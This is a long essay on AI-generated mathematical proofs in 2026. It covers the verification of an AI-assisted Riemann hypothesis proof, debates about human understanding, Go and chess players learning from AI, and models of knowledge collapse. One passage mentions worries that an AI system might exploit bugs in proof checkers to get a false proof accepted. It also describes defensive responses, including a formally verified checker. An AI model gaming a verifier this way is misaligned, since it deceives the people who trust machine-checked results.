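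2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

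The number theorist Andrew Sutherland (2026) published a log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored definition. A program called nanoda checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

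Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so it matters that other people ran them too. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found no errors when he repeated them, according to Techno-Science (2026). Claude Code only started the checkers, which are conventional programs that give the same answer whoever runs them.

The checkers could still contain bugs. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that researchers found a burst of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one try this unless someone asked it to. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm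 Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, both accepted Alpöge's proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

The proof could be wrong only if all these programs shared a mistake or the axioms were inconsistent. Mathematicians have much weaker evidence for most published theorems.

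The communities' statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Sutherland's checks include that result for one part of the family, the Dirichlet L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains. Alpöge expects to prove a further extension but has not yet done so.

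Certification also doesn't show which of the 17 million lines contain the new ideas. The proof is at level 3 on the scale of dependence because people can't yet follow its reasoning but can confirm the result with programs they understand.

### A rival draft and an undecided prize

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a second proposed proof appeared. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and had planned to spend another year on it. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft on his blog. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, feared that silence would strengthen the belief that human creativity needs AI.

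Masullo's draft is not yet a proof, and he says it isn't ready for submission. On page 522 he left a note reminding himself to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. Conrad had called the draft credible and without major gaps, which is hard to reconcile with the note. If Masullo can complete it, his proof would cover a wider family of functions than Alpöge's certified result, and at least one person would understand the argument.

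The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved.

### What mathematicians think

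In July, many mathematicians expected AI to remain an assistant. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 of them at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The most common use they described was finding techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, also used AI to fill gaps in proofs, but he started with his own picture of the project and told it which papers and methods to use.

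Two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, disagreed about AI's future role in the field. Yu Deng expected people to keep supplying new theories while AI worked out the technical details, and he expected mathematicians to change what they counted as technical. Jacob Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, thought AI would very soon be much better than professional mathematicians at everything they currently do. Several people at the congress said that AI would struggle to invent new frameworks. Tsimerman replied that people had said the same about competition problems and then about research.

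Events since then have favoured Tsimerman, at least on speed. In October, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, suggested that proving the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and gave "maybe 2050" as a date. The proof came 35 days later. Daniel Litt had bet in 2024, at even odds, that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and lost with about six weeks to go. One group of professional forecasters with strong records had put the chance of anyone, human or AI, solving another Clay problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

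Deng could still be right about the division of labour, since Alpöge says he chose the setting and the ideas to combine. But Claude's suggestion about theta lifts was more than a technical detail, unless mathematicians use that term very broadly.

After the Navier–Stokes claim, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin wrote that he expected that no one would ever again need him to prove a theorem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley two days later in which Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told students that their profession might not exist when they graduated. The angry audience interrupted nearly every slide.

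Reactions to the Riemann proof were more mixed. Bridson called it "an announcement of historic significance". On the first day, Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent sure that it was correct. He was very excited to learn why the hypothesis is true, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and that nobody fully understood it yet.

Others objected to how the proof was released. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Mathematicians have usually been able to assume that an author could answer questions about an argument. Hadari and Koberda credit Litt with the related point that institutions have long treated a mathematical text as evidence of both progress and its author's expertise, and now need to judge the two separately. Alpöge could reply that he gave people the means to check the theorem without trusting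 him. That answers worries about correctness, but there is still nobody who can explain the whole proof to other mathematicians.

Eugenia Cheng doubts that the result is mathematics at all. In a column summarised by The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. The comparison works less well if the purpose of mathematics is to know the results rather than to work out the proofs, and Maynard's excitement suggests that some mathematicians want both.

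### Making the proofs readable

Tao calls the remaining work "digestion", meaning absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context. Rubinstein has already posted a draft explaining the methods behind the Riemann proof, and other researchers are trying to condense the code into arguments that specialists can follow. Alpöge wants to write his own explanation and expects others to shorten the proof enormously. As of December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

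The quasi-Riemann proof is an encouraging example, since mathematicians had about six weeks to study it before the full proof appeared. Jonathan Keating of Oxford is quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* as saying that it uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Specialists can absorb a proof like that fairly quickly because they know most of the parts. At first glance, Keating thought the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different, so specialists may need much longer to absorb it.

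Anyone can use a theorem's statement without reading its proof, and the results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became theorems as soon as its proof was confirmed. Manderscheid therefore goes too far in arguing that mathematics loses its value without understanding, on the grounds that people can't apply a result if they don't know why it works. But people do need to understand the ideas in a proof to reuse them. Manderscheid's example is compressed sensing, a technique that made MRI scans much faster, which its inventors developed by combining ideas from several areas of mathematics.

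A few weeks is too short to judge premise 3. The mild reading already holds in mathematics, where verified findings are growing faster than understanding. Nothing so far supports the severe reading, that people will never be able to understand some of these proofs.

### Whether other fields will follow

Bridson told the BBC that mathematics is the canary in the coal mine for science and society. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. *Understanding AI* is less sure and suggests that a system that can solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

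Mathematics is unusual because people can check its results without experiments. Alpöge and Claude took six weeks to find a proof that one program checked in less than half an hour. The statement they proved was also short and precise, and experts had agreed on it in advance. Few claims in medicine are like that. Before a trial starts, people have to decide for whom a drug should be safe, at what dose and over how many years.

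On 25 November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate theory of quantum gravity that he had developed over months with GPT-6 Astra. A formal verifier could show that the theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but showing that it describes nature would require observations. Physicists have struggled for decades to design observations that would test such theories.

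Other fields may therefore have a different problem from mathematics. AI systems could propose far more drugs, materials or theories than laboratories can test, leaving a backlog of unverified claims. This would slow the growth of AI's lead, because unverified claims are a poor basis for further research. It could also be more dangerous than the backlog in mathematics if people acted on the claims before they were tested.

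Software is the field most likely to repeat what happened in mathematics, because people can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification. Lean (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. People can take their time understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it has no immediate practical applications. They may have less time to understand a program that runs a bank or a power grid if an AI system wrote it and a verifier passed it, but no engineer can explain how it works.

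## Whether people can keep up by learning from AI

The AI systems that gave mathematicians a backlog of proofs might also help them work through it. According to Hadari and Koberda, mathematicians already report that chatbots sometimes explain papers better than their authors do. If AI tutors became good enough, people could understand AI's results almost as fast as they arrived, and premise 3 might fail.

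### Knowledge or understanding

Whether people are keeping up depends partly on what counts as progress. The philosopher Alexander Bird argued in *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. On his view, a lucky guess isn't progress even if it is true, because scientists need good evidence to know something. Finnur Dellsén replied in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016) that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world.

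Suppose a team measures every tree in a forest. It learns thousands of new facts but understands the forest hardly any better. If someone then works out why the trees near the ridge are shorter, that explanation may add more understanding than all the measurements.

By Bird's measure, every correct paper in OpenAI's October release counted as progress once someone had checked it. Heidari and Mohseni argue that, on Dellsén's account, a verified finding is only potential progress until people can explain it, criticise it and build on it. So 2026 may have been the best year in the history of mathematics by Bird's measure but a fairly ordinary one by Dellsén's.

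Heidari and Mohseni expect people will often still be able to explain AI's results. They think heavy reliance on AI is a greater threat to people's ability to challenge those results and to maintain their research skills. An AI tutor that explains a proof well may therefore leave its students unable to find a mistake in the next one.

Mathematicians had this debate before AI. William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) applies his view to AI-generated proofs.

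Thurston had learned this from experience. Early in his career he quickly proved major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were warning students that he was solving all its problems. Thurston thought there was plenty left to do, but his papers were hard for outsiders to follow. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to explain his ideas and help others use them, and that field grew. If one unusually fast human could drive others out of a field, AI systems that publish hundreds of papers at once might do so more easily. But Thurston's later work suggests that people stay if someone makes the results accessible.

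### Four kinds of mathematical work

Hadari and Koberda divide mathematics into four activities, which they call knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out. These support each other and don't form a ranking.

Knowledge consists of results together with the arguments and evidence for them. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4² = 16. A student can confirm this rule with a few lines of algebra and still find it surprising.

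Understanding means grasping how ideas fit together. For example, a student can build a square of dots by starting with 1 dot in the corner and adding L-shaped borders of 3 dots, 5 dots, and so on. Each odd number turns one square into the next. The student can then try the same thing with a cube and find that layers of 1, 7 and 19 dots add up to 3³.

Mathematicians make sense of new results when they change their wider picture of a subject to accommodate them. In the nineteenth century, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai developed hyperbolic geometry, in which many lines through a point can be parallel to a given line, whereas Euclid's geometry allows only one. Other mathematicians eventually stopped thinking of geometry as the study of a single kind of space, and Felix Klein reorganised it around the symmetries of different spaces.

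Figuring out means finding concepts and questions that make an investigation possible. Hadari and Koberda's example is a 17-page handwritten letter that Robert Langlands sent to André Weil, proposing links between distant parts of mathematics. Mathematicians have since written thousands of pages on the research programme it started, and several have won Fields Medals for work on it.

Hadari and Koberda think AI has so far mostly added to knowledge. One critic of the October release asked where the conjectures were. People might therefore fall behind on results while still supplying most of the questions and concepts. Hadari and Koberda expect this division to last only for the near and middle term, since they see no reason why AI systems could not supply questions and concepts too.

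They use κ (kappa) for a community's mental and computing capacity. It covers the community's computing power, memory and time, how its members reason, how well they communicate and cooperate, and how well they form and retain abstract concepts. κ isn't a single number, and some of its parts may be impossible to measure.

Mathematicians needed computers to check the 17 million lines of code in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they still need people who can extract ideas from the proof and teach them. AI tutors could plausibly save time and improve communication, but it is much less clear whether they could help people form concepts that nobody can form now.

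### How quickly a backlog grows

Suppose people in a field can absorb 100 new results a year. In the first year 100 new results arrive, and the number grows by 50 per cent annually. The last column shows what happens if AI tutors triple the number of results people can absorb.

| Years from the start | New results that year | Share people can absorb | Share with AI tutors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
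| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 150 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 338 | 30% | 89% |
| 5 | 759 | 13% | 40% |
| 8 | 2,563 | 4% | 12% |

After five years, the share is 40 per cent with the tutors, about three times the 13 per cent without them. But the tutors only delay the decline. The number of new results triples every 2.7 years, so the share falls to any given level 2.7 years later than it would without tutors. Even tutors that made people absorb ten times as much would delay the decline by only 5.7 years.

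To stop the decline, the field would have to absorb 50 per cent more every year. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a conversation between the mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich, Kontorovich estimates that it usually takes three to five years of hard work to internalise a deep piece of mathematics for the first time. If people kept up by learning faster, after ten years they would have to learn about 58 times as fast as at the start, and master a four-year subject in less than a month. Training more mathematicians would help only briefly, since after ten years the field would need about 58 times as many.

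The example is pessimistic because it assumes the number of results never stops growing. If it levelled off after five years, the share would stay at 40 per cent with tutors or 13 per cent without them. Even while the share falls, a field that absorbs 300 results a year instead of 100 progresses much faster by Dellsén's measure.

### Whether a few ideas explain most results

People may not need to absorb every result, because in research one idea can explain many results. For example, a square of dots can show why the first n odd numbers always add up to n², and someone who understands it understands infinitely many sums at once.

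In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem he considers his second best. Its proof took only a few pages of fairly simple mathematics. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of this kind should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Bessis later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and the new language appears in a 700-page book by others. A newcomer who learned the definitions would have a good start on all of this work.

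If one idea explained 20 results on average, the 759 results that arrive after five years would contain about 38 ideas. A field that could absorb 100 ideas a year would keep up. But if the number of new ideas also grew by 50 per cent a year, learning ideas instead of individual results would delay the decline by only about 7.4 years. The reply works in the long run only if new ideas grow much more slowly than new results. An idea may also take longer to absorb than a single result.

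Nobody has counted the ideas in the AI proofs of 2026, and there are some reasons to expect many and others to expect few. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Daniel Litt writes that a human mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous work by AI has come from going through whole lists of open problems and solving some of them. Results found this way may have little in common. But the unit distance disproof drew on class field towers, a part of number theory that specialists already knew, so they only have to learn how to apply it.

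*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts a "checklist" model of progress, in which mathematicians work through a list of major problems, with an open-ended one, in which people keep renegotiating what mathematics is for. A mathematician who holds the second view would not measure the backlog by the number of solved problems, because one idea might solve two famous problems, while a minor problem might need an idea that changes a whole field.

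### Go players after AlphaGo

Go and chess offer the longest record of people learning from machines that outperform them. After losing to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. Professionals then had to decide how much of their tradition to keep.

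*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the program KataGo, which plays better than any human, chose the move it rated best and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one actually played. The player's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move with a 52 per cent chance of winning scored 97 if KataGo's choice had a 55 per cent chance.

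Go players' scores hardly improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. For most moves, the average improvement was about 0.60 points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up over a game.

Players also became more willing to depart from known sequences of moves. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in their records. Before AlphaGo, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, they improved by 0.52 points more than other moves did, which almost closed the gap.

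Memorising the programs' moves probably explains part of the players' improvement, because *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often people's moves match a program's. But Shin and colleagues found that moves improved even when they differed from KataGo's choice, as about 60 per cent did. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99 per cent of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also responded better when their opponent made a move the program would not have chosen.

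A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, and Shin and colleagues leave the causal question open. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps with this question. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The same article summarises another study, in which the improvement in players' moves levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. In terms of the absorption example, this looks like a one-off jump rather than the steady growth people would need to keep up with an improving source.

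Go players learned a lot from AI but remained far behind it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

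Better moves are only indirect evidence of understanding. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find particular chess ideas inside AlphaZero and teach them to people. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many continuations. The researchers looked for patterns in its neural network that separated the continuations it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. They then removed any concept that could be represented as well using human games as using AlphaZero's own games.

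Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common.

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after it. One went from none of 12 to five of 12, while another improved only from six of 16 to seven of 15. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts tested, the same on three and worse on two.

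In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time left a small weakness near the opposing king, which made it worthwhile to give up the queen several moves later. After seeing the idea, the grandmaster called it clever.

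Other lessons failed. One grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because the opponent could keep extra material, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to gaining space. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps out of habit.

The study had only four participants and no control group that did the puzzles without the lesson. Any improvement may have come from an easier second set of puzzles, or from players learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It also can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that another AI system could learn, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Many of those removed may have been familiar ideas or useful in only one position, but some may have been too hard to teach.

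Other evidence also suggests that AlphaZero's ideas overlap with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many ordinary human chess concepts in its network, although it was trained without human games. People and machines that face the same problem may therefore develop some of the same concepts, which would give teachers a place to start.

### Learning outside games

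Unlike research, Go and chess are easy to score and don't grow. A Go player in 2026 studies the same board as one in 1950, whereas a mathematician has to learn each new theory before using it.

Mathematics in 2026 provides a few real cases, though not controlled tests. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians published a paper on the unit distance disproof on the day OpenAI announced it. They had checked the argument and rewritten it in terms other mathematicians could follow. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, said he would have recommended it to the leading journal in mathematics without hesitation. Litt found the solution "quite clever and natural".

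The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture got similar attention. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026) cites a blog post in which Terence Tao set out to digest it. He published the post on 21 July, the same month the counterexample was announced.

Less famous results can be readable too, if someone rewrites them. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) presents solutions to eight problems from a long-running collection of open questions about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. An AI system called Aristotle found the solutions as formal proofs in Lean. The team had to turn these proofs into ordinary language, then revise the writing until it read naturally and had the level of detail a human reviewer would expect.

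These cases show that people can quickly absorb some AI results, but they probably make keeping up look easier than it is. Nine experts worked on a single argument, the unit distance disproof, and nobody could repeat that effort for each of 722 papers. The cases also show that a few specialists understood the results, but not how widely that understanding spread.

Having AI available doesn't guarantee that people learn from it. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood it less well, and were worse at finding errors, than people who learned without AI. They also didn't save a significant amount of time. The grandmasters, by contrast, had to attempt every puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's answer, which may be a better way to learn than asking for the answer first.

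### Whether some results are beyond people

Even excellent teaching has a limit if some results are beyond human understanding. People sometimes confuse this possibility with what Koberda and Kontorovich call the Solved Axiom, the claim that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI can solve together. Kontorovich compares the axiom to chess tournaments in which people teamed up with computers. The computers soon became so strong that a team tended to lose whenever its human overruled the machine.

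Koberda and Kontorovich accept the axiom only for the sake of argument, and neither thinks it is true today. The axiom is about the ability to solve problems, not the ability to understand the solutions. In the strongest version they consider, AI is also better than any person at explaining what it has done. People might then contribute nothing to new proofs but still understand more mathematics than ever before.

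Hadari and Koberda's account of κ supports the pessimistic view. They argue that a community's capacities could put some concepts permanently out of its reach. Such a concept might fit with everything the community knows, but no series of steps the community could take would lead to it. Translating it into familiar terms might work only partly, or not at all. A ceiling is therefore possible in principle, but their account doesn't show where it is or whether important results lie above it.

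A very long proof is not enough to show that people have reached the ceiling. For example, the sentence "This sentence has no proof shorter than a trillion trillion symbols", a variation on one Kurt Gödel devised in 1931, can be written in the language of a formal system. If it had a proof that short, the system would have proved something false, so if the system is reliable, the sentence is true. The system can prove it by checking every shorter candidate, but that proof would be far too long for anyone to read. People can still understand why the sentence is true, because the reason takes only a few lines outside the system. Similarly, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof may contain an argument that people can eventually follow.

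A better test would be whether people can understand an important proof when they give it priority. If they only have a backlog, they should come to understand the proof once enough good mathematicians work on it. If they have reached a ceiling, they will fail however much time they spend. A single failure would be weak evidence of a ceiling, since someone might find a better explanation the following year. Repeated failures would be strong evidence if the same people and AI tutors were succeeding with other long proofs, and if efforts to simplify the difficult ones had stalled.

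Someone would also need to test whether people had really understood. A person can have AI write a perfect explanation without understanding it, so Koberda and Kontorovich recommend having people explain the mathematics aloud and answer experts' questions. This test is hard to run when no human expert understands the proof yet. In that case, the first person who claimed to understand it could demonstrate this by using its ideas to prove something new without AI's help, and a formal verifier could check the result.

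The Riemann proof is an obvious candidate for such a trial. If mastering it takes as long as Kontorovich estimates for deep mathematics in general, mathematicians can expect to master it between late 2029 and late 2031. Their failure to explain it fully within weeks is therefore not evidence of a ceiling.

### Using what nobody understands

Kontorovich doubts that people will keep paying for mathematics that nobody understands. He compares producing it to having AI write thousands of moving novels that no one reads, and asks who would pay the electricity bill. Koberda points out that an AI system might use the unread theorems to develop technology that people want, which would be a good commercial reason to produce the theorems.

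James Evans and Eamon Duede raise the same prospect for science in *After Science* (2025). According to Heidari and Mohseni, Evans and Duede argue that AI may increasingly give people control over nature without understanding. Suppose an AI system designed a mixture of soil bacteria that doubled wheat yields in field trials. Farmers would be right to use it. If yields collapsed ten years later, scientists who understood the mixture could work out what had changed. Without that understanding, they could still run more trials but would have little idea what to test, and might have to rely on the AI system to find the fault.

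People may not be able to ignore the results they have no time to absorb, because AI systems may use some of them to develop people's crops or medicines.

Ted Chiang imagined human scientists in this position in *Catching Crumbs from the Table* (2000), a short story written as an editorial in a scientific journal. In the story, no human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Enhanced "metahumans" now make the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary people cannot take in directly. Human scientists interpret translations of the metahumans' papers and reverse-engineer their inventions. The editorial defends this as worthwhile science and points out that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

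Hadari and Koberda use a bleaker comparison, Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which scientists spend decades recording the behaviour of an intelligent ocean on another planet without coming any closer to understanding it. The cases from mathematics in 2026 are more like Chiang's story, because people have been able to interpret the AI results they have had time to study. But Chiang's scientists no longer make discoveries of their own, whereas Alpöge supplied some of the ideas behind the Riemann proof.

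## Whether people lose the ability to do research without AI

Even if people can follow AI's results, they may stop being able to get results themselves. Premise 4 is that they will. Experienced researchers could get out of practice, or newcomers could never learn the skills. The second would do more damage in the long run, because every experienced researcher eventually retires.

### A model of knowledge collapse

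*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes mathematically how good AI advice could erode what a society knows. It is a working paper by economists and has not been peer reviewed.

In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs general knowledge about diseases and context-specific knowledge about her patient. The two are complements, so each is worth more when combined with the other. Specific knowledge is even assumed to be worthless without general knowledge, since a doctor who records every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

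When a doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also a little about the disease, which other doctors can use. She makes the effort for her patient's sake, so if an AI system tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to work through the case, and other doctors lose her small contribution.

The model measures knowledge by its precision. X is the precision of general knowledge and Y is the precision of one person's specific knowledge. P(X) is the chance that a guess based on general knowledge is close enough to the truth to be useful, and it rises from 0 towards 1 as X grows. (The formula is P(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) A person who makes an effort e can expect a net benefit of

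a × P(X) + (1 − a) × P(X) × P(Y) − e^α/α

where a is the share of the value that general knowledge provides by itself. The last term is the cost of effort. Specific knowledge comes from three sources:

Y = Y₀ + λe + τ

Y₀ is what the person already knows, λe is what they learn through effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. P levels off at high precision, so someone with good advice gains less from extra effort.

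From one period to the next, general knowledge changes as follows:

1/X_next = 1/(X + Ke) + s

Ke is what everyone's effort adds to the common stock of knowledge, and K is larger in communities that share more of what they learn. The term s stands for change in the world, such as new diseases, which makes old knowledge less accurate. If nobody makes an effort, X shrinks towards zero.

A fall in general knowledge (X) also makes effort less worthwhile, which reduces X further. In the model, whether this becomes a spiral depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 4, there is a tipping point, and a community whose general knowledge falls below it loses the rest. Once the AI's precision passes a certain threshold, every such community loses its general knowledge, however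 much it had at the start. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but there is no tipping point.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

Acemoglu and colleagues do not fit the model to data. The table shows where their equations settle in the long run for one set of invented parameters (a = 0, α = 1.1, λ = 10, Y₀ = 1, K = 100 and s = 0.1).

| AI precision (τ) | Effort, relative to no AI | General knowledge (X) | Right about the general part | Right about the specific part | Net benefit |
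| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 6.6 | 99% | 87% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 5.9 | 99% | 88% | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 34% | 4.8 | 97% | 88% | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 10% | 3.0 | 92% | 89% | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 4% | 2.0 | 84% | 89% | 0.74 |
| 1.6 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 89% | 0 |

At first AI makes people better off, mainly by saving them effort. When the AI's precision is 1.0, people make a third of the effort they used to and are right about specific cases slightly more often. General knowledge has fallen, but not by enough to matter much. At higher precision there is little effort left to save, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. Just above a precision of 1.5, general knowledge can no longer sustain itself, and the AI's advice on specific cases becomes useless even though it is more precise than before.

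Each person in the model is right to use the advice, because their own effort makes no noticeable difference to the shared stock of knowledge.

The tipping point also rises as AI improves. With the same parameters and a precision of 1.0, a community loses its general knowledge only if X starts below about 0.2. At a precision of 1.4, the threshold is about 0.8.

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend limiting how precise AI's advice can be, for example by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge is already too low, they would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. They also find that better sharing of what people learn always helps. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives public forums and open repositories as examples of such sharing.

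Making advice worse on purpose would harm current patients for the sake of later ones. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider this politically infeasible and prefer better sharing. They also point out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the prediction of collapse depends. People might spend the time AI saves on harder problems and add more to general knowledge than before.

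The best available evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The model predicts this decline, but programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats, in which case the knowledge still exists but is harder for others to find.

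The model also fits doctors and programmers better than it fits researchers. In the model, nobody is rewarded for adding to general knowledge, whereas universities pay people to do that. An AI system that diagnosed patients perfectly would not remove a medical researcher's reason to study disease, but one that could also do the research might.

### If AI adds to general knowledge

In their basic model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi criticise this assumption, but Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in two extensions.

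In the first, better AI also helps people pool what they have learned. General knowledge still falls towards zero as AI becomes very precise, unless the pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

In the second, AI makes discoveries of its own, as it now does in mathematics. This adds a fixed amount D to the stock in each period:

1/X_next = 1/(X + Ke + D) + s

General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero. Suppose AI has a precision of 1.6, which caused a collapse in the table, but also adds 10 units per period, compared with the roughly 13 that people added when they had no AI. General knowledge settles at about 6.3, nearly as high as without AI, but people put in only about 7 per cent of their original effort.

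This result is closer to the concern behind premise 4 than the collapse is. X measures how accurate people's beliefs are, so a verified finding that nobody understands would count towards it. In this version of the model, a society is well informed, but its members have almost stopped finding things out. It would do badly on the withdrawal test, and its day-to-day decisions would not reveal this.

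### Cheap answers and narrower searches

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) had already used the same term for a different process. In its model, people keep looking for information, but in a narrower range of places.

Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to draw a sample from the whole curve, draw a cheaper one from AI, or do neither. AI's samples come only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings this estimate closer to the truth, so they have some reason to pay for rare knowledge once others neglect it.

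Peterson scores the gap between public knowledge and the truth from 0 to 1. The gap is 0.09 if AI's samples cost as much as the others, 0.22 if they are 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 if they are half price. It is smaller if people learn quickly which samples are valuable.

The loss gets steadily worse only if new generations replace old ones. In the model, newcomers assume existing public knowledge covers everything there is to know, and they search within it. For example, a student who learned the history of medicine from AI summaries might never suspect there were other traditions to look up.

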